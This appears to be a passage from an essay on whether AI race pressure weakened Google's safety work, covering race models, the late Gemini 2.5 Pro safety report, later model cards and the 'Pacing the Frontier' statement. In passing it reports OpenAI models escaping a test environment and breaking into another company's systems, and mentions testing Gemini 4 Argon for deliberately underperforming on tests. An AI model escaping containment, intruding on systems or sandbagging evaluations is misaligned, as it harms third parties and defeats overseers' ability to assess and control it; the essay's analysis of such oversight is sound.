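The percentages depend on invented numbers and aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, but first place among real AI models changed hands repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. A company that expects another chance in a few months has less reason to gamble on this one. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although some of them improve the product, since customers won't trust a coding agent that deletes their files.

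*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every team equally. In practice, a company whose model helps someone commit a serious crime would probably suffer more than its competitors, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it has its own reason to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the threat of a terrible disaster may not deter companies from racing. Companies usually delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very costly, but waiting loses its value if a rival may act first. If a catastrophe would harm every company no matter which one caused it, holding back offers little protection. In the paper's model, rivals keep racing however large the catastrophe would be.

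The teams in these models also have no employees. A company can improve its score by raising its capability as well as by cutting safety, and Brin was trying to raise Google's capability when he asked for longer hours. Retention grants protect that capability, and noncompetes hold back a rival's. None of these measures directly cuts safety, and a company that gets more work out of its researchers may have less need to cut it. But the people who test a model also get tired, and they work to the same release date as the people who build it.

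If the theory applies inside Google, safety work should suffer most when Google is just ahead of a rival or just behind one. Managers might shorten tests, move chips from safety research to training, or release a model before outside testers have finished with it. Outsiders can't check most of this because Google doesn't publish its safety budget or testing schedules, but they can see when it published its safety documents.

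### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google had promised to publish such documents. At a White House meeting in July 2023, it pledged to report on every major public release more powerful than existing models, according to Fortune (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing.

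Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report on 25 March 2025, a month after Brin complained about filters and urged staff to move faster in a memo. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that Google had already run safety tests. She said Google would publish a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model, when the full version came out. But days earlier, according to TIME, Google had given the model to all its free users, writing on X that it wanted to reach more people "asap".

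The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card appeared 22 days after the model's release, with only a brief section on safety. An AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with specific test results and concluded that the model was significantly better in areas such as hacking but not yet dangerous.

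That August, 60 British members of parliament from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international promises. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, which Nolan (2025) covered in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The signatories wanted Google to set a timetable for future safety reports and argued that it couldn't avoid its obligations by calling a public model experimental. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional.

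Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including by Britain's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, among them Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

Google could have finished testing and then taken weeks to write up the results, so the late document doesn't prove that it skipped any tests. The government institute's late access is more serious, because its findings could not have influenced the decision to release the model. The dates of the three private firms' tests are not public.

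Race pressure is a plausible cause of the missing report. Google believed it had the best model by "meaningful margins", its rivals were close, and it was clearly in a hurry to reach users. But it could have published a short summary of finished tests on the first day without delaying anything, so poor planning may explain the absence equally well.

Other laboratories were late too. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report on it 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI still had no safety report for Grok 4, a model released in July. However, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, which would make it about six weeks late. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby.

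### Safety documents for Gemini 3 and later

Google was much more punctual with later model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the date each card was last updated. If that date is the model's release date, the card was available that day.

| Model | Release | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 days later |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day |
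| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 (selected partners from 30 September) | By 13 October |

The last card in the list dates from 5 November 2026, five days before Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), so the list can't show whether Google published Carbon's card on time.

Safety reports that came out on time weren't always thorough. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also published a *Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on four kinds of severe risk: biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. In *Gemini 3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the report "highly frustrating to read" and thought it withheld important information, though he didn't believe the model posed a severe risk. One of his readers was glad that Google released the safety results with the model but objected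 that it hadn't named its outside testers.

Google then published less about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google ran the same kind of tests but only briefly summarized the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card covers a cheaper model and refers readers to an older model's card for the newer model's limitations.

Argon's documentation was far more detailed. On 13 October 2026, the day Kavukcuoglu announced access for everyone, Google's Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa described its precautions in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately does badly on them. On the self-improvement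 that Brin wanted, the report found that Argon didn't significantly speed up AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

These dates don't fit the pattern expected from the race model. Argon was level with OpenAI's best model when it came out, so the pressure to cut corners should have been close to its highest, yet Google published its most detailed report so far. Embarrassment over Gemini 2.5 Pro may have changed the company's habits. Since January 2026, a Californian law has also required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law can't explain why Google published the Gemini 3 Pro model card promptly, two months before that requirement began.

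But safety documents take few resources to produce compared with the rest of safety work. A company in a hurry could publish every report on time and still move researchers or chips away from long-term safety research without outsiders noticing. The delay of the 2026 flagship doesn't show whether the pressure reached safety work either, because the reported reason was weak performance, not safety.

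### Google staff ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not yet ask any company to slow down. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Many signatories feared that AI would soon design its own successors faster than people could control them.

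*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), reproduces the list of signatories as it stood that day. Of the 1,134 people listed, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Google's signatories included Dragan, who leads its work on AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. SmarterX, an AI education company, also named Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind with Hassabis, as a signatory.

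Even if all 191 Google signatories worked at Google DeepMind, they would be about 3 percent of a unit that had 5,600 employees the year before. Almost three times as many people signed from Anthropic, a much smaller company. Google's researchers may have been less worried, or less comfortable signing.

A few of them wrote directly about race pressure. Jon Wolverton, a senior software engineer, felt that competition led all the laboratories "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Swante Scholz worried that Google was contributing to a race that made a catastrophe more likely. Danny Sawyer, who works on frontier AI, thought that an attempt to slow down could do more harm than good, but he signed because he believed a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis. Wolverton and Scholz gave their opinions of the industry, but neither described a test that Google had shortened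 or a project it had cut.

Experts quoted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said that no company could credibly slow down alone because less cautious rivals would overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if they cooperated. Companies can still stop briefly, as OpenAI did when it paused its training after the break-in.

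Axios later reported that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Musk supported him. Hassabis had already publicly backed the ability to slow down before the July statement, according to Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed it. His support is evidence that one of Google's most senior people took the dangers seriously, but it doesn't show that Google felt less pressure, because people who can't leave a race on their own have the most to gain from an agreement to leave it together. A slowdown would also have suited Google commercially that September, when its best available model was well behind OpenAI's. Kavukcuoglu, rather than Hassabis, was running Gemini by then.
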